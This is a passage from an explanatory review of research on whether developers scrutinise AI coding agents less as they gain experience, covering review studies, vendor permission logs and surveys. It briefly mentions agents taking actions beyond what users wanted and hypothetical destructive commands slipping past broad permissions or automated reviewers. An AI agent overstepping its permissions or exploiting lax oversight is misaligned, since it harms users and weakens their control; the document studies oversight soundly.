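This doesn't show that the reviewers were still paying attention, because a developer who stops reading will also approve more and comment less. To separate the possibilities, researchers would need to compare the number of comments on early and late approvals, and do the same for requests for changes. If comments fell within each kind of review, the changing mix of reviews could not explain that decline.

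The median time from opening a pull request to a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late halves. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in the queue and then received less active inspection. Longer waits are consistent with a growing workload, but nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading. The researchers acknowledge that the delay might also come from a change in when agents submitted their work.

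At most, these results show that experienced reviewers approved agents' work somewhat more often and wrote less about it. The study did not examine whether they took more care over risky code, new versions or an agent's recent failures, or whether they missed more faults. Checking these would help show whether reviewers had updated their view of the agents or were acting out of habit.

### What reviewers wrote

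Three months later, a follow-up used the same 11,429 reviews to examine the wording of the comments. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, expected habituated reviewers to write vaguer and more repetitive comments, and hoped that the change in language would appear early enough to serve as a warning. They analysed 10,104 inline comments using four measures of how informative a comment is:

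- how varied its vocabulary is
- how unpredictable its mixture of words is, known as Shannon entropy
- how often it refers to specific code, such as a file, a function or a line number
- whether it asks a question, includes code or calls for an action such as renaming something

None of the four measures showed a reliable decline as reviewers gained experience. The share of comments that made a request or asked a question went from 73.3% in the first tenth to 70.7% in the last, with no steady trend. Average comment length was 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end. Among 339 reviewers with at least six comments, about as many went up as down on every measure. The result held when the researchers looked only at longer comments.

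Comments can become rarer while staying equally informative, because these measures describe only the comments that reviewers wrote. If the billing developer used to comment on all of ten changes and now approves five without comment, those five don't count toward the averages, and her comments on the other five can be as precise as before. The earlier study's totals work out to about 18 words per comment in the first tenth and 17 in the last, so reviewers wrote fewer words mainly because they wrote fewer comments.

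This makes one version of the habit explanation less likely, in which reviewers keep commenting on everything but with less and less thought. It doesn't show whether they chose well which changes to pass without comment. A developer who has learned where the agent goes wrong and comments only on those parts could produce the same averages as one who reads only when she has the energy.

The researchers did find that individual reviewers' comments changed over time. They used a language model to represent each comment as a point in space, with similar comments close together. A typical reviewer's later comments were further from her earlier ones than they would be if her comments were divided at random. But different reviewers' comments shifted in different directions, and the shifts may have nothing to do with how carefully they reviewed. For example, if a project builds its login page in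 March and its payment page in June, even the most diligent reviewer will write different comments in the two months.

Approvals also changed before comments did, contrary to expectations. Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into 50 stages of experience and tested whether earlier changes in one series helped to predict later changes in another. Changes in approval predicted later changes in how often comments referred to specific code. Prediction in the opposite direction was weak and appeared at only one of the four time lags they tried. A company that monitors the wording of its reviewers' comments should therefore not expect early warning of a change in approvals.

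That result is limited evidence because it concerns only one of the four measures, which had no overall downward trend, and describes averages over hundreds of people. It does not show that any particular reviewer started approving more and only then began to write differently. Approvals of people's pull requests fell in the first study but showed no clear direction in the follow-up. Both findings are evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but the gap between agents and people may have grown less than the first study suggested.

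### Comments on code that people wrote

If agents' good record were making reviewers careless, comments should have fallen on agents' code and held steady on other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* provides data for a rough check over a longer period. It compares the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and from October 2025 to June 2026. The researchers measured how many inline comments human reviewers left per line changed, on merged pull requests that had received a human review.

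By June 2026, reviewers were leaving 1.44 comments per thousand lines on pull requests with detectable AI use, 36% of the early-2024 rate. On pull requests with no detectable AI use, they were leaving 1.82, or 46% of the early-2024 rate.

Much of that fall came from larger pull requests. Comments per pull request, which can be calculated from the published totals, fell less.

| Reviewed pull requests | Lines changed per pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per pull request |
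|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected, early 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| No AI use detected, June 2026 | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| AI use detected, October 2025 | 492 | 2.19 | 1.08 |
| AI use detected, June 2026 | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

Comments per pull request fell by 24% where the researchers detected no AI use, close to the 22% fall that Yu and colleagues found for agents' work. For pull requests with detected AI use, the number varied from month to month but was about the same in June 2026 as eight months earlier. By the end, reviewers were writing the same number of comments on both kinds of pull request.

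These figures weaken an explanation specific to agents. Good experience with Copilot gives a developer no reason to read a colleague's code less closely, whereas a heavier workload would lead her to comment less on everyone's code. Larger changes could have the same effect if reviewers tend to leave one or two comments on a pull request regardless of its length.

However, the division between the two groups is unreliable. The researchers identified AI use from traces such as an agent's signature in a commit, and many tools leave no such traces. By 2026, much of the code in the "no AI use detected" group probably came from AI systems, and its reviewers may have known. The measurements also compare whole populations, so they cannot show whether any individual commented less over time. They are most useful as a warning against attributing a decline in comments on agents' code to trust in agents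 without a comparison group.

### Projects that review more than they used to

Most other research on agents' pull requests follows projects rather than individual people, and its results are mixed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull request histories of 2,860 public projects for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, the figure was about 12%, compared with about 14% for people's pull requests. The share of projects that merged every agent pull request unreviewed fell from 34% to 13%.

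Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found. Both results can be right, because one study measures whether anyone reviewed a change and the other measures what experienced reviewers did when they reviewed one. If a billing team started requiring an approval for every change, its share of unreviewed changes would immediately drop to zero, even if half of the new approvals took ten seconds. The periods the two studies cover also overlap for only a few months in mid-2025.

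Each study can also miss changes that the other would detect. If a developer stops reviewing the agent's work and merges it directly, Yu and colleagues have no review to count, so their figures could understate a decline in scrutiny. And new projects that reviewed agents' work from the start could have lowered the overall unreviewed share even if no established team became more careful.

Even within one dataset, whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's can depend on whether the agent counts as the author. In an average project, the only person involved in 40.1% of the agents' merged pull requests was the one who submitted them, usually the developer who had given the agent its task. If the agent is the author, that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and about 65% of agents' pull requests received an independent review, compared with 48% of people's.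 The figure for agents drops to about 25% if the agent is considered a tool, because the developer was then checking their own work.

Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects choose which agent changes to review according to risk. Among projects that sometimes merged without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. Habit alone would not produce this pattern, but overloaded teams might triage in the same way. Leaving tests unreviewed also carries risk, because a faulty test can hide a serious bug.

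A third study found that merge rates hardly changed over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods and estimated the chance that a project would merge an agent's pull request in each. For popular Python projects, the chances were 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If projects kept merging the same share while reviewers approved more often, reviewers may have been asking for fewer corrections. Either lower standards or better first attempts by the agents could explain that, and the two studies covered different projects.

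*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, provides the most direct evidence on track records. For each pull request, it counted how many from the same agent the project had already merged. Projects accepted 37% of fixes from agents that had never submitted a pull request to them, and 31% from agents that had submitted some but had none merged. Acceptance was 51% after one to four merged pull requests, 58% after five to 19, and 70% after 20 or more.

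Earned trust would produce this gradient, but a long record can also result from high acceptance. A project that welcomes agents will merge most of what they submit and soon reach 20 merged pull requests, while one that dislikes them never will. To show that the record itself matters, researchers would have to find the same project, or better the same reviewer, becoming more accepting as the record grew. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that their effort depended on a pull request's scope, its supporting evidence and whether someone would take responsibility for it. These answers cannot rule out an effect of the record, because people may not notice how much a familiar agent's name affects them.

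*Merged, Not Measured* also looked at fixes that projects merged or rejected without any written human comment. Copilot's silently merged fixes were in projects that had typically merged 13 of its earlier pull requests, while its silently rejected ones were in projects that had merged one or two. This looks like approval based on reputation, but the fixes also differed in content. The merged ones more often replaced existing code, while the rejected ones mostly added new code. Codex's fixes showed the same difference in content.

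A further test held the project and the agent constant. The researchers gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected, without revealing which was which. The model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs. Developers' decisions therefore still tended to follow something visible in the code, which would be unlikely if most of them approved everything on sight. Each pair needed a rejected fix, so the test leaves out projects that accept everything.

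In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia (2026) tracked merged code in 182 projects and found that each ten-point increase in a project's share of unreviewed changes was associated with about 6% more maintenance work on agents' code. Projects that skip review may also test less or plan less carefully, so reviewing more would not necessarily reduce maintenance by that much. The association still suggests that at least some of the missing reviews would have been worth doing.

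## Usage logs: accepted suggestions and delegated permissions

By the time a developer opens a pull request, she has accepted or ignored many suggested lines and decided which commands an agent may run. Companies that make coding tools log these choices for huge numbers of people, and GitHub and Anthropic have both published totals from their logs. Both companies sell these tools, choose which totals to release, and benefit when developers delegate more.

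### Accepted suggestions in Copilot

GitHub's Copilot started as autocomplete, showing suggested code ahead of the cursor that the developer could accept or ignore by typing on. In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) examined the logs of 934,533 users and found they accepted about 30% of suggestions. Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive at the time. *GitHub*, an ITPro news article about the study, gives acceptance rates of 28.9% for the first three months of use, 32.1% for the next three, and nearly 34% for the sixth month alone.

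The rise showed no sign of slowing after six months, and Dohmke and colleagues attribute it partly to growing trust. But users also learn how to get better suggestions, for example by writing a clear comment first, and GitHub was improving Copilot in the meantime. The researchers report that the increase holds when they control for fixed differences between users, so it isn't just a result of dissatisfied people leaving. However, Copilot was changing as each user gained experience, so following the same user over time cannot separate growing trust from a better Copilot.

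Accepting a suggestion also commits a developer to very little. She can usually see all of it at once, and accepting a nearly correct line and fixing it is often quicker than typing the line herself. As she gets used to doing this, she may accept more suggestions while still checking the code as closely as before. Even in the sixth month, users turned down about two-thirds of Copilot's suggestions.

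Developers in the least active fifth on GitHub before using Copilot accepted 31.9% of suggestions, compared with 26.2% for the most active fifth. Dohmke and colleagues treat acceptance as a sign of productivity and conclude that less experienced developers benefit more. Less experienced developers may also be worse at noticing faults. The researchers note in a footnote that research into possible overreliance was still under way.

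*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions with a coding assistant that a large technology company built for its own staff. Developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one, and this share was one of the two most important predictors in the researchers' model.

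Growing trust could produce this result, but so could lasting differences between developers. If one developer writes routine web pages and accepts 40% of suggestions every week, while another writes unusual algorithms and accepts 15%, their past acceptance rates predict their future ones even though neither developer's trust has changed. Jiang and colleagues found that seven days of history identified the same significant predictors as 30 or 60 days, which is little evidence that a long record matters more than a developer's current habits and tasks.

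The other leading predictor was the version of the code editor, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the version of the AI model. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions. We would expect the opposite if better models led developers to accept more suggestions, although developers who delay updates may differ in other ways.

Jiang and colleagues built their model so that a coding assistant could hide suggestions a developer would probably reject. The company already used a simpler filter. Such filters make acceptance rates even harder to interpret. If a developer would accept 30 of 100 suggestions and the filter hides 40 of the other 70, her acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50% without any change in her trust or in the code she accepts.

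### From approving actions to interrupting them

Letting an agent act without asking is a bigger commitment than accepting a line of code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code users did this in interactive sessions, looking only at people who signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

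More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. Beginners who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic sees the rising interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". The Decoder points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That could be appropriate if most turns go well, so the low rate doesn't show whether they are watching.

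Interruptions could also have increased without users becoming more watchful. Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on complex tasks, and acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder ones. Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a typical turn and her turns become twice as long, the chance rises to nearly 10%, even though she is no more likely to interrupt in any given minute.

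Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic does not break these reasons down by experience, so the additional interruptions could reflect impatience as well as vigilance.

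It is also unclear whether experienced users stop the agent more often overall, because automatic approval removes their chance to reject individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and so rejected 7%. If a turn includes five prompts and users reject each with that probability, they would reject at least one action in 30% of turns. Switching another 20% of sessions to automatic approval would then eliminate rejections in about 6% of all turns, which is more than the four-point rise in interruptions. With only two prompts per turn, the loss would be less than 3%, and experienced users would be stopping the agent more often than before. This assumes that Anthropic does not already count rejections as interruptions.

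Developers may also interrupt an agent too late. Monitoring therefore works well in place of prior approval when the agent is editing files they can restore, but poorly when its actions are fast and irreversible.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that many developers watch their agents, but not that they watch more closely when they delegate more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they monitored the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said it was because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

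Wu and colleagues also tested whether respondents who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other safeguards. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards was statistically significant. In 48 of 77 other comparisons, respondents who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The researchers surveyed developers only once and relied on self-reports, but they found no sign that developers compensate for delegating more.

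### Who reaches 750 sessions

Anthropic published its study on 18 February 2026, 152 days after the earliest sign-ups it counted. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was an unusually heavy user who must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who disliked Claude Code had probably stopped using it long before.

A change in the mix of users could by itself produce the rise in automatic approval. Suppose a fifth of new users always turn it on and the rest never do. If the first group is three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 43% of those who get there. The rate of automatic approval will have more than doubled even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Automatic approval may also lead to more sessions, because a developer who doesn't have to answer prompts can get through more of them.

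Developers do seem to differ a lot in how much autonomy they give agents. Wu and colleagues asked respondents about this for 11 kinds of work, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. A comparison of beginners with long-term users can therefore easily become a comparison of cautious people with relaxed ones. To find out how experience changes behaviour, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their early sessions to their later ones.

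Even then, the analysis would have to separate the effect of experience from the effects of product improvements and familiarity with the settings. Users could reach 750 sessions only late in the study period, when they may have had better models than at the start. Anthropic also notes that some users may simply have been changing a default that never suited them. A developer who wanted automatic approval from the first day but didn't find the setting until the third week would look as though she had gradually come to trust the agent.

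Anthropic argues that better models cannot fully explain growing autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so better models could also produce a smooth rise. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the fall.

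### Fewer interventions and better results

Data from Anthropic's employees offer some support for the idea that people supervise an agent less because it has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while Anthropic reports interventions as an average per session, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded. If neither the agent nor the employee noticed a fault during the session, Claude could easily have counted the task as a success. The data are therefore better evidence that employees got more of what they asked for than that they missed fewer faults.

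Anthropic concludes from these and other figures that models can handle more autonomy than users currently give them. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The study's success measure is another reason for caution, because it comes from Anthropic's own staff, who may be much better than typical customers at judging when to let Claude work unsupervised.

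Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests that people who delegate more do not necessarily get worse results. Each instruction from users who seemed to be experts in the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. Expert sessions were also more than twice as likely to end in success backed by evidence such as passing tests.

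Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so the experts in this study were, to some extent, people who showed signs of checking. A developer who knows what to look for can give an agent plenty of freedom and still supervise it well. But the study compares people with different levels of knowledge, so it does not show how one developer's checking changes as the agent's successes accumulate.

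### Approved prompts, rejected plans and standing permission

The August 2026 announcement in which Anthropic made automated review the default also gave more detailed figures on how Claude Code users grant permission.

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan that Claude proposed | 39% of plans |
| Created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
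| Had ever bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started a session with permission prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of prompts that users rejected had fallen from 7% in the March post to 3%. Allow-rules should have pushed this figure up, because they remove routine commands and leave a larger share of unusual ones for users to judge. If Anthropic calculated both figures in the same way, either the agent was proposing fewer objectionable commands or users were objecting to fewer of them, but the totals do not show which.

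Many of the allow-rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. The billing developer might create such a rule so that the agent can run a test script, but the rule would also let the agent run a Python script that deletes the customer database. Anthropic does not specify whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with rules. In the first case, 48% of active users have given the agent nearly unlimited permission to run commands, and in the second, about 24% have.

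The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A rule normally stays in force until someone removes it, so the share can keep rising as users accumulate rules over time, even if people are not becoming more willing to create them. The 62% who had ever skipped prompts is also cumulative.

Standing permission can be a sensible response to experience. After approving the same code formatter 200 times, a developer learns almost nothing by approving it again. But a broad permission rule also covers commands she has never seen, and it stays in place when the vendor releases a new model or she switches from working on an internal report to working on the payment code.

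#### Selective attention or routine clicking

The contrast between prompts and plans shows that users do not approve everything without thinking, and it fits how they divide work with the agent. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. They may reject plans often because plans concern the choices they most want to make themselves, and because rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a revision.

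Paying attention to plans makes the agent more likely to build the right thing, but it doesn't necessarily prevent dangerous actions. A good plan to remove duplicate invoices can still lead to a command that deletes the originals. To establish that users pay attention where it matters for safety, the logs would have to show them examining dangerous commands more closely than harmless ones.

The overall approval rate cannot show this, because most prompts are probably harmless. It also doesn't show whether reading every prompt would be worth the effort. Suppose reading a prompt takes a developer five seconds, which costs about 14 cents at $100 an hour. If reading catches half of all dangerous commands and each would cause $20,000 of damage, it is worthwhile if more than about one prompt in 72,000 is dangerous. Anthropic has not published how often prompts are dangerous in ordinary work. In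 its experiment with 1,053 testers, most approved a planted dangerous command, but they risked nothing by doing so.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. At least a tenth must therefore have reported both taking extra care with risky requests and becoming less careful over time.

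In the same survey, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission when experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its vendor. Some interviewees said they became more willing as they gained experience with a particular agent. Others said they had too many requests to read, and one said that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". An approval in a vendor's logs can therefore result from earned trust, habit or overload.

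Wu and colleagues found weaker evidence that people are careful where it matters. Their respondents were somewhat less likely to approve risky actions without close review. 21% often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files this way, compared with 36% for use of the internet or connected tools. But the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. These people may use agents more or face more prompts, but they also have more reason to be careful.

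Vendors could test this more directly with response times, which they probably already have. They could check whether experienced users still take longer to respond to deletion commands than to harmless ones, and whether users slow down after a serious mistake or a change of model.

So far, vendors have mostly published figures that support their product decisions. In February, Anthropic described experienced users as active monitors and advised against rules requiring people to approve every action. In August, it said users approved prompts by reflex, and it made automated review the default. The two accounts are compatible, because someone can ignore prompts but watch the agent's output. Both also favour fewer prompts. Cursor, which also sells a coding agent, makes a similar case. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after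 enough repeated prompts, but they give no measurements. Their article introduces an automated reviewer that is now the default for new Cursor users.

In its March post, Anthropic is more cautious about replacing human judgement. Its automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. Employees had denied some of those 52 actions, so at least some were still reading the permission prompts.

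Automated review will also make future logs harder to compare with these. Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7% of chats in Cursor's new mode interrupt the user even once. If the automated reviewer handles routine actions and passes only doubtful ones to people, approval rates could fall sharply without anyone becoming more careful.

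## Company records and surveys over months and years

An employer's records can cover code review and the months after a merge, whereas a vendor's logs usually stop when the session ends. The most detailed such records come from the software company where He and colleagues followed 802 developers. The records cover 196,212 pull requests over 28 months, from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the developers did not yet use AI at the start of that period, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

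The company, which sells customer-support software, puts no limit on its developers' use of commercial AI coding tools, so He and colleagues treat its gain in output as an upper bound on what other companies should expect. The strain on its reviewers may be unusually large for the same reason.

### Three times as many changes

By April 2026, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had about doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share with an automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

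People were commenting on more changes than before, even though these percentages make it look as if they were doing much less reviewing. For every 100 pull requests the company handled earlier, it handled 310 later, and the table applies the percentages to those numbers.

| What people did | Earlier, out of 100 | Later, out of 310 | Change per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | About 65 | Up about 10% |
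| Approved silently | 50 | About 145 | Nearly doubled |
| Did not review | 11 | About 100 | Not applicable |

The monthly records fit this estimate. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. He and his colleagues also aligned each developer's history to the month they started using AI, and found that silent approvals again grew faster than commented reviews.

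Part of the decline was due to company policy. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The lack of human review for those changes is not evidence that reviewers trusted the agent.

### Workload or earned trust

Reviewers with a fixed amount of time for careful reading would produce this pattern. If the billing developer can spare three hours a week to read other people's changes closely and her queue doubles, she reads as many closely as before and approves more of the rest at a glance, even if her opinion of the agent hasn't changed. He and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that demand for review outgrew the reviewers' capacity and the company kept up by routing work around careful human review rather than speeding it up.

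Waiting times support this explanation. Before the surge, 90% of the merged pull requests that got a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. If reviewers had cut back mainly because they trusted the agents, they should have had time to spare, and their remaining careful reviews should have become faster. However, reviewers may have kept careful review for the hardest changes, which take longer anyway.

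Reviewers also didn't treat AI-authored changes more leniently than others. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers who had come to trust agents more than people should have commented less and merged faster. The increase in comments is a weaker finding than the delay because it depended more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

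This comparison cannot show whether scrutiny of agents' work was falling over time. If reviewers commented on every kind of change half as often as a year earlier, AI-authored changes could still get 9% more comments than the rest. The researchers also don't know how the company attached its labels. By the end, few changes were unlabelled, and those may have been mostly simple edits.

Earned trust could also explain why the number of reviews with comments stayed at three a month. Each reviewer may have received twice as many changes while the share worth commenting on halved, because the agents had improved or the reviewers had learned what they could safely skip. But these two trends would have to cancel almost exactly, whereas a fixed amount of reviewing time would keep the number steady without any coincidence.

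Trust in agents and reviewers' workload are hard to separate because they grew together. Three months after developers started using AI, their output was about 1.5 times what it had been before, and after nine months it was about twice what it had been before. By the time a reviewer had seen hundreds of good changes from agents, her colleagues were also sending her far more changes to review.

He and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to link the gains in output to particular AI models. As a check, they tested for the effect of a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did. If 28 months of detailed records cannot separate the effect of better models from that of growing use, they probably cannot separate either from the effect of trust.

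Quiet weeks might help show whether reviewers write fewer comments because they are overloaded or because they trust the agent. When half the company is on holiday and few pull requests arrive, an overloaded reviewer should start writing comments again, while one who trusts the agent should spend the extra time on other work. The result would be harder to interpret if overload and trust work together, as they seem to have done in the flight simulator.

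As automated review spreads, the billing developer has another reason to read less, even if she isn't overloaded and the agent has no good track record. Suppose 2% of changes have a fault that would cost $5,000, and reading a change costs $40 and catches half of these faults. Reading a change then averts an expected loss of $50, which is more than it costs. If an automated reviewer has already removed 40% of the faults, reading averts only $30, which is less than it costs. It averts even less if she and the automated reviewer tend to notice the same faults.

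### Reverts and escaped defects

He et al. found that as review thinned, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. That share might have risen if reviewers had been letting more faults through. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times what it would have been without AI, while the number of all pull requests was 1.8 times as high.

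This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a company whose software kept crashing would have reverted many more changes. It is much weaker evidence about escaped defects in general, because developers revert only changes whose faults someone has noticed. Even then, the billing developer may ask her agent to fix the faulty change instead of reverting it, especially if later code depends on it.

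Rapid growth also makes the share of changes that are reverted look too low, because this month's reverts mostly concern changes from earlier months, when fewer changes were made. If output grows by 10% a month and a typical fault takes three months to surface, dividing this month's reverts by this month's pull requests understates the true rate by about a quarter.

Bug fixes rose faster than reverts. By the same measure, developers opened 2.6 times as many pull requests to fix bugs and 2.1 times as many for new features. The extra fixes may have repaired faulty AI-written code, or developers may finally have had time for old bugs. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the company's issue tracker. They also sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which could have inflated the count of fixes.

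To look for repairs more directly, the researchers checked what developers did in the week after their change was merged. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after an AI-authored change than after another change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

The test is imprecise, however. Authors typically opened a bug fix within a week of about 45% of merges, and most of those fixes were probably unrelated to the merged change. With so many unrelated fixes, a real increase in faults from one change in 200 to one in 100 would be almost impossible to detect. He and colleagues accept that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

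### More time on checking, and more reliance

Developers can report in surveys how they divide their time, which pull request records don't show. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Of these engineers, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant. Their work had shifted from creating code toward verifying it, and it shifted modestly further over the six months. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI system, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

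A developer can spend more of her week checking code while giving each change less attention, so this need not conflict with evidence that developers check less. Suppose the billing developer used to write code for 20 hours a week and check it for five. Now she writes for eight hours and checks for six, so checking has gone from 20% to 43% of her combined writing and checking time. If she has three times as many changes to check, she spends 60% less time on each.

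The engineers reported their own impressions, and Vella and Blincoe recruited them largely through professional networks. Participants had to be using an AI assistant at the time, so the survey left out people who had given up on one. Surveying the same people again is still an advantage, because a change in their answers cannot come from a change in who answered.

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey with two years of logs from programming tools made by JetBrains, where several of the researchers work. JetBrains invited 1,231 developers to take the survey, but only 62 gave usable answers. Of those, 38 (61.3%) said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they first adopted them, and nine (14.5%) said it had fallen.

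The logs came from 800 other developers, half of whom used JetBrains' AI assistant regularly by 2024. The logs recorded actions such as typing, deleting and starting the debugger, but not trust or review. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the AI users' deletions rose by about 102 a month, compared with about eight a month for non-users. The AI users may have been discarding or reworking more of what the assistant wrote, but they were also typing much more, and the count included every press of the backspace key.

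Developers who came to rely more on AI did not always become less suspicious of it. One regular user told the researchers, "If something was done by AI, I'm actually more paranoid about it." Timing limits what either study shows about coding agents, because the JetBrains logs end before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 and Vella and Blincoe's second survey came only two months after its release.

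### Trust among heavier users

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey of 242 people conducted in August and September 2026. People who had used AI tools longer and more often also trusted them more. The correlation was 0.58, so differences in use account for about a third of the variation in trust.

Their trust score covers more than whether respondents believe the agent's work is correct. It averages answers to four statements, including that AI tools make the respondent more productive and that they are willing to hand over more work as they gain experience. The researchers note that agreement with these two rises with use almost by definition. But heavier users were also more likely to say they trusted their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks. Among those who used coding agents, 36% agreed with this statement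 and 47% disagreed.

The survey took place only once, so it doesn't show that using agents builds trust in them. People who trust agents will use them more, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using them. Of the respondents who gave a country, 63% worked in Germany, and many respondents were power users who volunteered.

Concern about becoming too reliant on AI did not change with use. Of the agent users, 58% were concerned and 30% were not. If experience had persuaded people that dependence was harmless, the heaviest users should have worried less. But the question doesn't specify the danger, so developers who are concerned may fear different things, such as missing a fault in an invoice or forgetting how to program.

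Among the same respondents, 86% of agent users said that a person should have all or most of the responsibility for deciding whether a change is ready to ship. Fewer wanted a person to lead the search for gaps, risks and problems in a change, with 36% choosing mainly or only the person, 36% choosing mainly or only the agent, and the rest wanting an equal split. A developer who divides the work this way will still approve every change but may find few of its faults herself.

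Surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, show a similar link between how often people use AI and how they view it. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62% of respondents overall and 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI. In a smaller survey described in *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users.

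### Why Stack Overflow's surveys showed falling trust

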